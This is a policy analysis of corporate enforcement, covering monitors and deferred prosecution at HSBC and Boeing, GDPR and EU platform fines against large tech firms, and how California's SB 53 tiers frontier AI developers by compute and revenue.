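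The company pays the monitor, though prosecutors must approve the budget. According to *Independent Corporate Compliance Monitors as Vehicles for Restoring Social License*, a monitor evaluates the company's internal controls and compliance programme, recommends changes, and reports to both the company and the government. Because the monitor answers to both, it is unclear whose agent the monitor is.

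At the end of a Criminal Division settlement, the company's leaders must personally certify, under penalty of law, that it has an effective compliance programme. If prosecutors are satisfied, they ask the judge to dismiss any charge. If the company breaks a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors can take the company to trial on the original charge and use its signed confession as evidence. Boeing's agreement let prosecutors alone decide whether the company had broken it.

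### HSBC

In December 2012 prosecutors charged HSBC, one of the world's largest banks, with failing to maintain an effective programme against money laundering and with handling transactions for clients under US sanctions. The bank admitted the violations and agreed to pay $1.92 billion, then a record for a money laundering case, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Prosecutors deferred the charges for five years, and HSBC accepted a monitor.

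The monitor, Michael Cherkasky, did the same job for the Federal Reserve and Britain's financial regulator. Under the agreement, as described in *Leopold v. DOJ* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026), HSBC had to give him access to any documents, facilities and employees he reasonably asked for. His reports went to the bank, the Justice Department and the two regulators, and the agreement kept them confidential.

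Some of Cherkasky's findings became public anyway, because John Gleeson, the judge who approved the agreement, ordered the Justice Department to file quarterly public progress reports. In his first review, Cherkasky found weaknesses in the reliability of HSBC's customer data and in its transaction monitoring systems. He recommended that the bank's pay committee be able to cancel top executives' entire bonuses if they failed to build an effective programme.

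Cherkasky's next report, in January 2015, was more than a thousand pages long. According to the Department's summary, HSBC had made progress, but was too slow to improve its culture and technology. Some senior managers had pushed back against unfavourable findings by the bank's own auditors, and a final audit report was more favourable to the business as a result. HSBC's leaders moved to reassign the managers responsible and cut their bonuses.

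This is fairly good evidence that a monitor can uncover what a fine alone would not. HSBC might have penalised those managers without Cherkasky, but prosecutors would have been much less likely to hear about them. It is weaker evidence that HSBC had reformed, since Cherkasky still found "significant, current deficiencies" two years into the agreement.

Hubert Dean Moore, an HSBC mortgage customer, asked the court for the full report because he wanted to know whether the bank still had problems. Gleeson ordered its release in 2016, with redactions, and remarked that he was not a "potted plant", according to the University of Virginia School of Law's *Second Circuit Ruling on HSBC Deferred-Prosecution Agreement Suggests Judges Are Potted Plants*. An appeals court reversed his order in July 2017. It held that he had encroached on the executive's power to enforce the law by choosing to oversee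 the agreement at all, according to the summary in Justia's *United States v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A* (2017). Five months later prosecutors moved to dismiss the charges, saying HSBC had complied.

The journalist Jason Leopold and BuzzFeed then sued for the report under the Freedom of Information Act. In January 2026 a federal judge who had read the redacted version ruled that the Department could withhold the whole report, because publication would harm future monitors' relationships with foreign regulators, who had shared information in confidence. That harm was enough, although the judge thought further redactions could address the risk that criminals would exploit the report, and doubted that a ten-year-old account of the bank's failings would still undermine public confidence in the bank. The dispute has since moved to the appeals court in Washington, where a business coalition filed a brief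 in favor of keeping the report secret in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Leopold v. DOJ* (2026).

The public has little evidence beyond the Department's word that HSBC eventually reformed. Even if released in full, the monitor's report would describe the bank only as it was two years into a five-year agreement.

### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. According to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), prosecutors alleged that two employees had misled the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, about changes to a flight control system, and pilots' unfamiliarity with that system caused both crashes. Boeing was not charged with building an unsafe aircraft. It admitted responsibility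 and received a deferred prosecution agreement the day it was charged. The agreement required Boeing to improve its compliance programme but did not impose an independent monitor.

The victims' families had no part in the negotiations. In February 2020 the Department had told a representative of some of the families that Boeing was not under criminal investigation. It later called this an "inadvertent internal miscommunication". Judge Reed O'Connor found in 2023 that the Department had violated the families' legal right to confer with prosecutors, but concluded that he had no power to change the agreement.

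In May 2024 the Department told O'Connor that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce a programme to prevent and detect fraud. In July Boeing agreed to plead guilty, serve probation and accept an independent monitor. O'Connor rejected the deal that December, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor.

The rejection turned out to help Boeing. Fortune (2025) reports that it left the company free to contest the charge, and that the two sides renegotiated for six months, during which Donald Trump returned to office. In May 2025 they agreed to a non-prosecution deal with no guilty plea. Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion, split between fines, compensation for the families, and its own safety and quality measures. It would also choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor.

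The Justice Department argued that its deal with Boeing secured "meaningful accountability" and immediate public benefits, that Boeing had made real progress on compliance, and that a trial might fail. A jury had already acquitted a Boeing technical pilot. Judge O'Connor sharply criticized most of these arguments in *United States of America v. The Boeing Company* (2025), decided in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas. He called the claim about trial risk "unserious" because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession to every element of the charge. He also thought it made no sense to trust Boeing to pick its own consultant after the government had insisted that the company could not reform itself.

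O'Connor dismissed the charge anyway, in November 2025. Binding precedent allowed him to refuse only if prosecutors had acted in bad faith or given no real reasons, not because he disagreed with their reasons. Some families asked the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court, to reverse the dismissal and set the new agreement aside, but it refused in March 2026. The judges held that the Department had not violated the families' rights as victims and that the court had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. They also read the new agreement as letting prosecutors charge Boeing again if it breaks that one too.

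The case is strong evidence against relying on the threat of prosecution. Prosecutors had a confession and had declared a breach, but they still did not go to trial. Boeing did pay for the breach, but it ended up with a more lenient agreement than the one it had broken. A rejected plea and a change of administration had a lot to do with that, so another company might not be as lucky. Still, a long agreement signed today will span several elections, and some of the prosecutors who inherit it may want to drop the case.

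Two cases can't establish that a monitor is the reason HSBC complied and Boeing, which had no monitor, did not. The companies and their crimes were very different, and in both cases the only official verdict on compliance came from the prosecutors who had negotiated the deal.

### Repeat offending and the "corporate death penalty"

A better test would compare how often similar companies reoffend after an agreement and after a conviction. Lund and Sarin's figures show that many large companies reoffend, but not whether convictions would have prevented it. Comparing the two groups is hard to do well because prosecutors choose which companies get agreements, and they may choose those they already expect to obey the law.

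More evidence exists on the main argument for avoiding convictions, which is that a conviction could destroy the company. Arthur Andersen, then a leading accounting firm, collapsed after prosecutors charged it over its work for the energy company Enron, and prosecutors have worried about repeating this ever since. Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, examined what happened to convicted companies, which he says nobody had studied before.

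Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* reports that Markoff, using Garrett's data, found 51 publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010. Thirty-six were still in business on the same stock exchange, with no merger or change of name. Eleven had merged or found a buyer on favourable terms. Only four had failed, and he judged that none did so because of the conviction. Many of the guilty pleas also imposed compliance programmes, so prosecutors can convict a company and still require such a programme.

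These results seriously weaken the argument that a conviction would destroy any large company, but they are less conclusive than the title suggests. Even if convictions destroyed one company in twenty, a sample of 51 would contain no such failures about 7% of the time. Selection is a larger problem, because prosecutors may have given agreements to the companies that a conviction would have destroyed and convicted only those that could survive it. Markoff also counts only business failures, and a company can lose contracts and lay off thousands of people without failing.

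Markoff accepts that a conviction can threaten some companies' core business. He would keep deferred prosecution for those cases and ask for guilty pleas from the rest. An accounting firm loses its business if it can no longer audit public companies, while a manufacturer convicted of bribery can usually keep manufacturing. The law professor Samuel Buell, quoted in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*, notes that BP and Siemens survived guilty pleas and that Andersen was "already gravely wounded" by its connection to Enron. He adds that if prosecutors never impose the reputational damage of a conviction, large companies face no credible criminal threat.

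### When mandated reforms are justified

Arlen and Kahan, both law professors, object instead that prosecutors order too many reforms, whether or not the company is convicted. Normally the law sets out in advance what all companies should do to catch crime among their employees: run an effective compliance programme, report violations and cooperate with investigators. A company that fails to do these things pays a larger penalty if a crime occurs. In a settlement, however, prosecutors act as regulators of one company, creating new duties for it after the fact. The company can be liable for breaching those duties even if nobody commits another crime.

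Arlen and Kahan argue that fines under general rules usually work better than mandated reforms. They think mandated reforms are justified only when a company has "policing agency costs", meaning that its senior managers benefit personally from weak compliance at the shareholders' expense. Suppose a new compliance system would cost a company $5 million and save it $20 million in expected fines. Shareholders would want the system, but it would also stop some dubious sales that earn the senior managers $3 million in bonuses, and the managers own few shares. Doubling the fines would raise the company's expected savings to $40 million but barely change the managers' own calculation.

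The reforms then have to address that problem, either by placing precise duties on named people who can expect to answer for a breach or by moving responsibility to people who don't share the managers' incentives, such as outside directors or a monitor. General improvements to corporate governance don't qualify. Arlen and Kahan also say mandates are probably unnecessary when the company has a controlling shareholder with the power and incentive to discipline managers, when senior managers reported the suspected crime before anyone threatened to expose it and then cooperated fully, or when the company has since changed hands or otherwise transformed itself.

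HSBC fits this account well. Senior managers were softening audits of their own business, and Cherkasky's proposed power to cancel bonuses was aimed at their incentives. Boeing's arrangement fits it badly because the company's own management chose the consultant who would oversee it.

The argument's weak point is its reliance on fines. If a fine is too small to make shareholders want better compliance, the company will underinvest in compliance even when its managers serve the shareholders perfectly. This is a real possibility for the largest companies, since repeat offenders in Lund and Sarin's data paid little relative to their size. Mandates might then be useful as a second-best option, although larger fines would address the problem more directly.

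The best argument for leniency itself is that it encourages companies to report crimes. Companies can often detect their employees' crimes much more easily than the government can, so Arlen and Kahan want the law to reward companies that report them. The reward has to be large. If a company discovers a crime that the authorities have a 20% chance of finding, and the penalty is $100 million, staying silent has an expected cost of $20 million, so reporting saves the company money only if it cuts the penalty by more than 80%.

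That argument supports leniency for companies that come forward, but it counts against leniency for companies that don't. If the same company expects to bargain its penalty down to $50 million if caught, the expected penalty for staying silent is only $10 million, and the discount for reporting has to exceed 90%. Every generous agreement with a company that waited to be caught makes self-reporting less attractive to the next one. Self-reporting is already rare, as Gibson Dunn's figures showed.

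### Secret reports

Veronica Root Martinez, a law professor who studies corporate monitors, thinks the public should learn whether a company's reforms worked. In Duke Law's *Professor Veronica Root Martinez on improving transparency around corporate monitorships* (2023), she lists the usual arguments for keeping monitors' reports secret. The reports may contain trade secrets or customers' information, and employees may stop trusting a monitor whose findings will be published. Some people think the public doesn't need to read the reports because the government already does. Companies also fear that the reports would help people sue them, a motive she says often goes unstated.

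She wants each monitorship to end with a second, short report, published on the websites of the company and the agency, that explains what the monitor and the company did and why anyone should trust the company now. The report would name the monitor, who would attest that it is true. She doesn't propose publishing the existing reports, because they are long and technical and monitors might respond by giving their findings orally. Ideally Congress would require the short report, but she considers that unrealistic and suggests SEC disclosure rules and a government-wide policy instead.

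Monitors' reports can be made public. Volkswagen's settlement over diesel emissions cheating required its monitor's reports to be public, and they appeared on a website. Publication may be harder for a bank like HSBC, whose monitor relied on confidential client information from several countries. A short report on results would avoid most of that difficulty, but it would also give a company and its monitor more room to leave out embarrassing details.

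### The retreat of 2025 and 2026

Under the Justice Department's 2023 policy, prosecutors had to weigh ten factors when deciding whether to require a monitor, with no presumption either way, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Clarifies Monitorship Factors and Monitor Selection Considerations*. Galeotti replaced that policy on May 12, 2025, arguing that monitors, though sometimes effective, can "impose substantial expense and interfere with lawful business operations".

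When deciding whether to impose a monitor, prosecutors must now consider the risk of another crime that significantly affects US interests, whether a regulator already provides enough oversight, how good the company's compliance programme is at the time of the settlement, and whether the company can test and update that programme on its own. If they impose a monitor, they must cap the hourly rates, approve a cost estimate before each phase, and meet jointly with the monitor and the company at least twice a year. Galeotti also warns prosecutors not to assume that a company isn't taking compliance seriously because it resists a monitor's recommendation.

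Some of these changes are reasonable, because a monitor who has an open-ended budget and can't be fired by the company has little reason to finish early. But the changes also give the company more opportunities to narrow the monitor's work, and a monitor is most useful when investigating something the company doesn't want examined.

Under the new policy, the Department also began reviewing all existing monitorships to decide whether they were still necessary, Mondaq reports. According to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Criminal Division Updates (Part 1)* (2025), a companion memo told prosecutors to minimise the length and collateral impact of their investigations, and the office of the division's head would track cases to make sure they ended quickly. Long investigations harm innocent companies, but a deadline helps whichever side can wait longer, which is rarely the government.

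Boeing signed its non-prosecution agreement seventeen days after Galeotti's monitor memo. Some of the memo's factors weighed against a monitor, because the Department credited Boeing with improving its compliance programme and the FAA oversees the company. But the memo treats a history of crime under a regulator's supervision as a reason to impose a monitor, and Boeing had admitted to deceiving the FAA itself. Prosecutors could have justified a monitor under the same policy.

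Gibson Dunn counted 74 settlements in 2025, 14% fewer than the average of about 86 in the three previous years. This is a much smaller drop than the changes in policy might suggest, but many of the 2025 cases must have begun under the previous administration, so a larger fall could still follow. It is also hard to say how much less companies reform when prosecutors decline to impose a monitor, because so few monitors' results have ever been public.

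### What carries over to an AI developer

A frontier developer that deceived a federal agency about what its model could do could face a criminal case, much as Boeing did for deceiving the FAA. Prosecutors would have to prove the deception, but not that the model was unsafe. Regulators can also use monitors, as the Federal Reserve did with HSBC, so an AI developer might get one without any criminal charge.

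Arlen and Kahan's test would probably justify a monitor at some developers. If executives' pay or standing depends on releasing a model first, they may gain personally from weak safety testing even when it hurts the company. The test works less well for a developer controlled by its founders. A controlling shareholder who bears the fines has a reason to keep managers in line, but may also be the person most determined to release the model. If a failure would mostly hurt people outside the company, even managers loyal to the company will do too little to prevent it unless the expected penalty reflects that harm.

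Finding a suitable monitor would be difficult. Under Galeotti's criteria, candidates need expertise in the case's subject, independence from the company and enough resources. Former prosecutors and large consulting firms can meet these criteria in bribery or money laundering cases. The people best able to judge whether a frontier model is dangerous are likely to have worked for a frontier developer, and many will own shares in one. The rule against financial interests and employment in the previous two years would exclude some of the strongest candidates for any given case. Experts from a rival lab could pass that rule and still have an obvious conflict of interest. The government would also need its own technical staff to tell good nominees from weak ones and to judge whether a monitor's request for more testing was worth the money.

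A monitor at an AI developer would also need much more than documents and interviews. HSBC had to provide whatever its monitor reasonably requested. A similar obligation for an AI developer would have to cover unreleased models, training records, internal safety test results and enough computing power to run new tests. Otherwise the monitor would have to rely on the developer's own evidence to check its work. The company and the monitor would often disagree about what is "reasonable", because this access would expose the company's most valuable secrets.

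Monitorships are slow compared with AI development. Galeotti allows about three months just to select a monitor, and Cherkasky's first annual follow-up report came more than two years after HSBC signed. In that time, a frontier developer could replace the model that led to the case several times. A useful agreement would therefore have to cover how the company tests and releases every new model, and require the monitor to report before each release instead of once a year.

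The arguments for secrecy would be at least as strong for an AI developer as they were for HSBC. A detailed account of how a model's safeguards fail could help people get around them, and it might describe a system that millions of people were using that day rather than a bank's ten-year-old weaknesses. Root Martinez's short public report would be easier to defend, because the monitor could say whether the developer had run the tests it promised and delayed any release because of the results, without explaining how to defeat the safeguards.

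## What did privacy and platform law do to small and large technology companies?

Regulators in Europe have repeatedly pursued the largest technology companies over privacy and fined them billions of euros, but have collected almost none of the money. Small companies probably lost more to compliance costs than to fines. Privacy enforcement is the closest precedent for AI safety law, partly because two of its main targets, Google and Meta, also develop frontier AI models.

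The main law is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It covers almost any organisation that handles personal data, from a tennis club to Google. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

### Why the same rule can cost a small company more

Some of the work of complying with a law like the GDPR is much the same for every company, such as getting legal advice and writing a privacy policy. Other work grows with the business, such as answering users who ask for their data. If the fixed part costs *F* a year, the rest costs a fraction *v* of revenue, and revenue is *R*, then compliance takes up a share of revenue equal to

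*F*/*R* + *v*.

If compliance has a fixed cost *F* of €100,000 and a variable cost *v* of 0.1% of revenue, a company with €1 million in revenue would spend 10.1% of it on compliance, and a company with €10 billion would spend 0.101%.

However, *v* may well be higher for the large company, because more rules apply to it and regulators watch it more closely. We can't tell from the arithmetic alone which company bears the heavier burden.

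### Websites and apps after the GDPR

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied web technology vendors, which supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. They compared the vendors used by more than 27,000 leading websites before and after the GDPR took effect. Within a week, websites' use of vendors fell by 15% for EU residents. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%.

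Most of the increase came from vendors that use personal data, and vendors owned by Google and Facebook (now Meta) gained share. Websites take a legal risk when they pass visitors' data to a vendor, so those without time to check every vendor might reasonably keep the well-known ones. If that is the explanation, the law helped the largest companies without being designed to.

Johnson and colleagues found that the overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018 and persisted only among advertising vendors, the category that regulators scrutinised most. Websites may have cut back because they feared enforcement and relaxed when there was little of it, though the timing alone can't prove this. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, draws on the same research to conclude that small and medium-sized companies are "increasingly disadvantaged".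 That conclusion is too strong, because the effect had largely faded within eight months.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the entry of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. In their model of the app market, the law reduces both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

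These numbers are probably too high. The study has no control group of apps not subject to the GDPR, so the estimate would include the effects of anything else that changed in the Play Store in 2018, such as Google's rules for removing apps. Many of the apps that disappeared may also have had hardly any users, and a company can lose an app without failing. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because a purge of abandoned apps wouldn't explain it, but that estimate also lacks a control group.

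*Before and after GDPR* (2021) found that the law had no large effect on how third-party tracking was distributed across apps on the UK Play Store. If most developers hardly changed their tracking, they probably weren't spending heavily on compliance, which makes it harder to believe that compliance costs drove out a third of all apps. The study also suggests that smaller tracking companies such as AppLovin and Chartboost may have an advantage over the market leaders, because the public knows less about them and regulators scrutinise them less.

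### The peak at mid-sized companies

The best data on compliance costs by company size come from the United States and cover regulation in general. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) estimated how much of a company's wage bill goes on complying with rules, by combining records of the occupations each workplace employs with information on the tasks each occupation performs. Between 2002 and 2014 the average was between 1.34% and 3.33%, depending on how broadly they counted compliance work. The total for 2014 was $239 billion, or $289 billion with capital costs.

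The share of the wage bill that companies spend on compliance rises with company size and then falls. According to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*, the share at companies with around 500 employees is 47% higher than at the smallest companies and 18% higher than at large ones, which implies that the share at large companies is about 25% higher than at the smallest. If compliance costs were entirely fixed, the share would fall steadily as companies grew.

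Trebbi and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for this pattern. Fixed costs explain the fall in costs from mid-sized to large companies. Tiered rules, which exempt companies below a certain size, lower costs for the smallest. Regulators may also scrutinize the smallest companies less.

The study may understate compliance costs at the smallest companies because it counts only employees, and a ten-person company is more likely to hire an outside lawyer than to employ one. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers respond that outside advisers account for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, according to industry surveys. These figures suggest that leaving out advisers has little effect on the total, but their share could be much higher at tiny companies. The study also cannot count companies that never opened because of the rules.

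The results are still a good reason to doubt that regulation always weighs most on the smallest companies. Much depends on whether a law exempts them. The GDPR mostly doesn't, so its fixed costs are more likely to burden them most relative to their size. Under a tiered AI law, the heaviest relative burden could fall on a developer that has just outgrown the exemption and has to build a compliance department while competing with far larger companies.

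### Ireland's uncollected billions

Under the GDPR, one national regulator usually takes the lead on a company that operates across Europe. For Google, Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn, this is Ireland's Data Protection Commission, because their European headquarters are there.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has not spared large platforms. The Irish Times' *How Ireland's regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026) counts fifteen decisions against them that led to enforcement action, eleven of them against companies owned by Meta. The largest fine was €1.2 billion, imposed in May 2023 for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together data regulators from across Europe, had instructed the Commission to impose a fine. The Board's power to do this gives some protection against a national regulator becoming too close to companies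 that its country depends on for jobs and tax.

By January 2026 the Commission had collected only €20 million, or 0.5%, of the €4.04 billion in fines it had levied over six years, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026). Most of that €20 million came from a single €17 million fine that Meta paid in 2022. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the total levied had reached about €4.5 billion, with still barely €20 million paid.

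Under Irish law, a fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, and the Data Protection Commission cannot collect it while an appeal is pending, according to the Commission's *Decisions* page. The companies therefore aren't refusing to pay money they owe. They took legal action against thirteen of the fifteen decisions and accepted the other two, which fined Meta €17 million and Twitter €450,000. But WhatsApp, which Meta owns, is fighting a fine of only €5.5 million because it says it complies with the rules. Contesting such a small fine fits Posner's point about precedent.

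Delay is worth a lot of money. If a company can postpone a fine *f* for *t* years, earns a return *r* on the money in the meantime and pays no interest, the expected penalty falls from *pf* to

*pf*/(1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>.

If a company can delay paying a €1 billion fine for six years and earn 8% a year on the money, the fine costs it about €630 million in today's money. If the company also has an even chance of overturning the fine on appeal, the expected cost falls to about €315 million, plus legal fees.

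### How long the cases took

The table shows six of the larger GDPR fines. The second-to-last column compares each fine with the parent company's worldwide revenue in the financial year before the decision. The Irish appeals were pending in February 2026.

| Company | Case began | Decision | Fine | Share of revenue | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WhatsApp (Meta) | December 2018 | August 2021 | €225 million | 0.3% | Under appeal |
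| Amazon | 2019 | July 2021 | €746 million | 0.2% | Annulled, March 2026 |
| Instagram (Meta) | September 2020 | September 2022 | €405 million | 0.3% | Under appeal |
| Facebook (Meta) | August 2020 | May 2023 | €1.2 billion | 1.1% | Under appeal |
| LinkedIn (Microsoft) | 2018 | 2024 | €310 million | 0.1% | Under appeal |
| Google | February 2020 | September 2026 | €403 million | 0.1% | Awaiting court confirmation |

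As a share of revenue, even the largest fine was only about a quarter of the 4% maximum, and the others were below a tenth of it. These shares are close to the 0.55% that Lund and Sarin found for repeat offenders in American criminal cases. As with the American fines, a small share doesn't prove that a fine was too low, but companies were far from certain to have to pay, which is a reason for larger fines.

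The Google case is the slowest. The Data Protection Commission (2026) opened its inquiry in February 2020, after consumer groups complained about how Google handled people's location data. It issued its decision more than six and a half years later, covering what Google did between May 2018 and February 2020, and gave Google six months to comply. An AI regulator working at this pace would be ruling on models that had been out of use for years.

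Amazon's case was decided much faster but has taken far longer to resolve. Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, opened its investigation in 2019 and in July 2021 imposed what was then the largest GDPR fine, for using personal data to target advertising without a valid legal basis. An appeals court annulled the fine in March 2026 because, according to PPC Land (2026), the CNPD had skipped two analyses that the law required. In August, CNPD president Tine Larsen told RTL Lëtzebuerg (*No Annulatioun vu 746 Milliounen Euro Strof*, 2026) that the regulator was examining whether Amazon had acted negligently or intentionally, and whether the fine and other measures were proportionate. She could not say when the CNPD would decide.

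The CNPD lost partly because the EU's highest court developed the relevant rules after the regulator had issued its decision. Regulators who bring the first cases under a new law take this risk, and a company that can keep a case going for five years has more chances to benefit from a change in the law.

The CNPD (2026) notes that the court upheld nearly all of the regulator's findings about Amazon's violations, and that Amazon had obeyed the order to change its practices before the hearing. The regulator has an interest in calling this a success, but the court also recorded Amazon's compliance. So far, the order has changed Amazon's behaviour, while the fine has cost it only legal fees. The order might have worked less well without the threat of further penalties that came with it.

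Meta's eleven Irish decisions are weaker evidence that fines don't deter than they first appear, because several concern conduct from before the group's first large GDPR fine, which Meta's WhatsApp received in August 2021. That conduct includes security breaches in 2018 and the storage of some passwords in readable form, which was discovered in 2019. The long delays make deterrence hard to measure, because regulators are still punishing conduct from the law's first two years.

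### Facebook's broken order and the American settlements

The Federal Trade Commission's two cases against Facebook are a better test, because the second enforced the settlement of the first. In the first, the agency accused Facebook of deceiving users about who could see their information. In 2012 Facebook accepted an order that required better privacy controls and regular outside assessments for twenty years but imposed no fine. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated that order.

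The 2019 penalty was about 9% of Facebook's revenue in the previous year, more than double the maximum percentage under the GDPR. This is strong evidence that authorities sometimes impose large penalties on giant technology companies. It is also evidence that the original order, which required outside assessors but imposed no fine, did not make Facebook comply, at least if the agency's charges were right.

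Meta's legal trouble continued after the $5 billion. In 2024 it paid $1.4 billion to settle a Texas case over biometric data. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years to settle a child-safety lawsuit by 29 states (Hong 2026, *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement*). The states accused Meta of designing Instagram to be addictive and misleading the public about its safety. Meta also agreed to limit users under 18 to two hours a day by default and to have an independent auditor. The states began investigating in 2021, according to the Virginia Attorney General, so this case also took about five years.

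The states' settlement is more than twelve times the size of any other that Hong lists from the previous four years. But it is only 1.17% of Meta's market value, and $1.7 billion a year is about 1% of its 2024 revenue. How much it deters depends on what Meta earned from the features in question, which isn't public. The required changes to the apps may well matter more than the money.

One big advantage of a settlement for the authorities is that a company that has agreed to pay doesn't appeal. The American agencies got firm commitments of billions of dollars while the Irish regulator waited for its courts. But regulators can get such terms only when the company fears a trial, as Meta did when it faced 29 states and a possible jury. A regulator whose fines take a decade to collect has much less bargaining power.

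### The two platform laws

The EU designed its later laws mainly for the largest companies. Under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, the strictest rules apply only to services that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. The European Commission enforces the law against these services, while national authorities supervise smaller platforms, which have fewer duties (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). The largest services must assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, pay for independent audits, give researchers access to data and pay an annual fee towards their supervision.

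The Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide revenue. It can also close a case without a fine if the company makes binding commitments to change, which Peers compares to a settlement. A ban essentially requires a company to refuse to remove illegal content, and a court has to be involved.

The Commission issued the first fine in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million two years after opening its case. It later targeted Temu, a Chinese shopping platform. In July 2026 it fined AliExpress, another Chinese shopping platform, €550 million for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products. *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the largest penalty yet under the Act. The fine is roughly 0.5% of the annual revenue of Alibaba, AliExpress's parent company.

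The Digital Markets Act, a companion law, aims to keep the biggest platforms open to competitors. In April 2025, thirteen months after opening the cases, the Commission imposed the first fines under the act, €500 million on Apple and €200 million on Meta. Each fine was about 0.14% of the company's revenue in the previous year, while the maximum is 10%. Both companies appealed.

These cases moved faster than most of the large GDPR cases, which is an argument for giving one central authority a short list of companies to watch. But the fines were small relative to revenue, and faster decisions don't prevent slow appeals. In a competition case under older EU law, Google fought a €4.1 billion fine over its Android software for eight years before losing its final appeal in July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google loses final appeal over record €4.1 billion EU Android fine*). A determined authority can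 win in the end, but by then Android's market position owed a good deal to eight more years of sales.

Companies also challenge rules before being fined. Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando argued in court that the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act should not cover them. Both lost and appealed. Companies contest orders as well as fines. In September 2026, Google appealed an EU order to share data, warning of "irreversible harm" (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026). AI companies will soon be familiar with such arguments, because the Commission added ChatGPT to the strictest tier in August 2026.

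### Small organisations and ordinary fines

European regulators do act against small organisations. The Irish Data Protection Commission has issued decisions about a credit union, a domestic violence charity and an operator of five nursing homes. Many of these cases began when the organisation itself reported a data breach, which the GDPR often requires. A regulator that relies on such reports will hear most from organisations that obey the law.

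Fines in ordinary cases are usually small. *GDPR Enforcement in Luxemburg* (2026), by the international law firm CMS, reports that Luxembourg's data protection regulator, the CNPD, issued six fines in 2025, ranging from €1,277 to €175,000. Even if all six had been €175,000, they would have totalled €1.05 million, or at most €35 for each of the country's more than 30,000 companies. An hour of a lawyer's time costs more than that. In a typical year, the average small company there almost certainly spends far more on complying with the GDPR than it loses in fines.

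Fines still matter to small companies. Many would spend less on compliance if they didn't fear them, and an average of €35 doesn't help a company that has to pay €175,000. But their main complaint would be about the cost of complying with the rules, and the remedy for that is a simpler law or an exemption rather than more lenient enforcement.

Small companies are also less able to delay a fine by appealing, because an appeal, like compliance, has a large fixed cost. If an appeal costs €300,000, it is worthwhile for TikTok, which is contesting a €530 million fine, but not for a nursing home fined €20,000. The nursing home will probably pay, even though it has the same right to appeal.

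## Which AI developers do the safety laws cover, and what can a violation cost them?

Laws written specifically for the most advanced AI models mostly don't apply to small developers. California's law allows fines only for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. On paper, that is the opposite of what research on corporate crime would lead us to expect. But the fines are tiny for companies that large, and the law's main duties don't seem to apply to most of the models Anthropic released in 2026.

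### California's three tiers

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, classifies developers by the computation they use in training and their revenue (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or individual calculations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started training, such a model using that much computation themselves. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

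At $2 an hour per chip, 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost roughly $140 million. A chip that performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to complete them.

| | Below 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Above, with revenue up to $500 million | Above, with revenue over $500 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public documents | None | Basic report on each new frontier model | Safety framework, and reports that summarise risk assessments |
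| Reports to the state | None | Critical safety incidents | Incidents, and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Whistleblower protection | None under SB 53 | Yes | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel |
| Maximum civil penalty | None | None | $1 million per violation |

A developer in the middle column has legal duties, including a duty not to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 sets no fine for breaking them. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. SB 53 also leaves other laws in force, so the state's Attorney General could try to use one of them.

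Revenue is a poor measure of an AI developer's resources, so this tier, which looks designed for startups, can also include well-funded labs. A lab that had raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing could easily afford a $140 million training run, yet it would not have to publish a safety framework, and the state could not fine it under SB 53. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million while narrowing the bill.

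A large frontier developer has to publish a framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, decides whether its safeguards are good enough, uses outside evaluators and protects its models from theft. The state can fine the developer for not following that framework. However, the developer writes the framework itself, and according to the Assembly's analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards. A developer that promises little therefore has few commitments it can be fined for breaking. It can also weaken its promises later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

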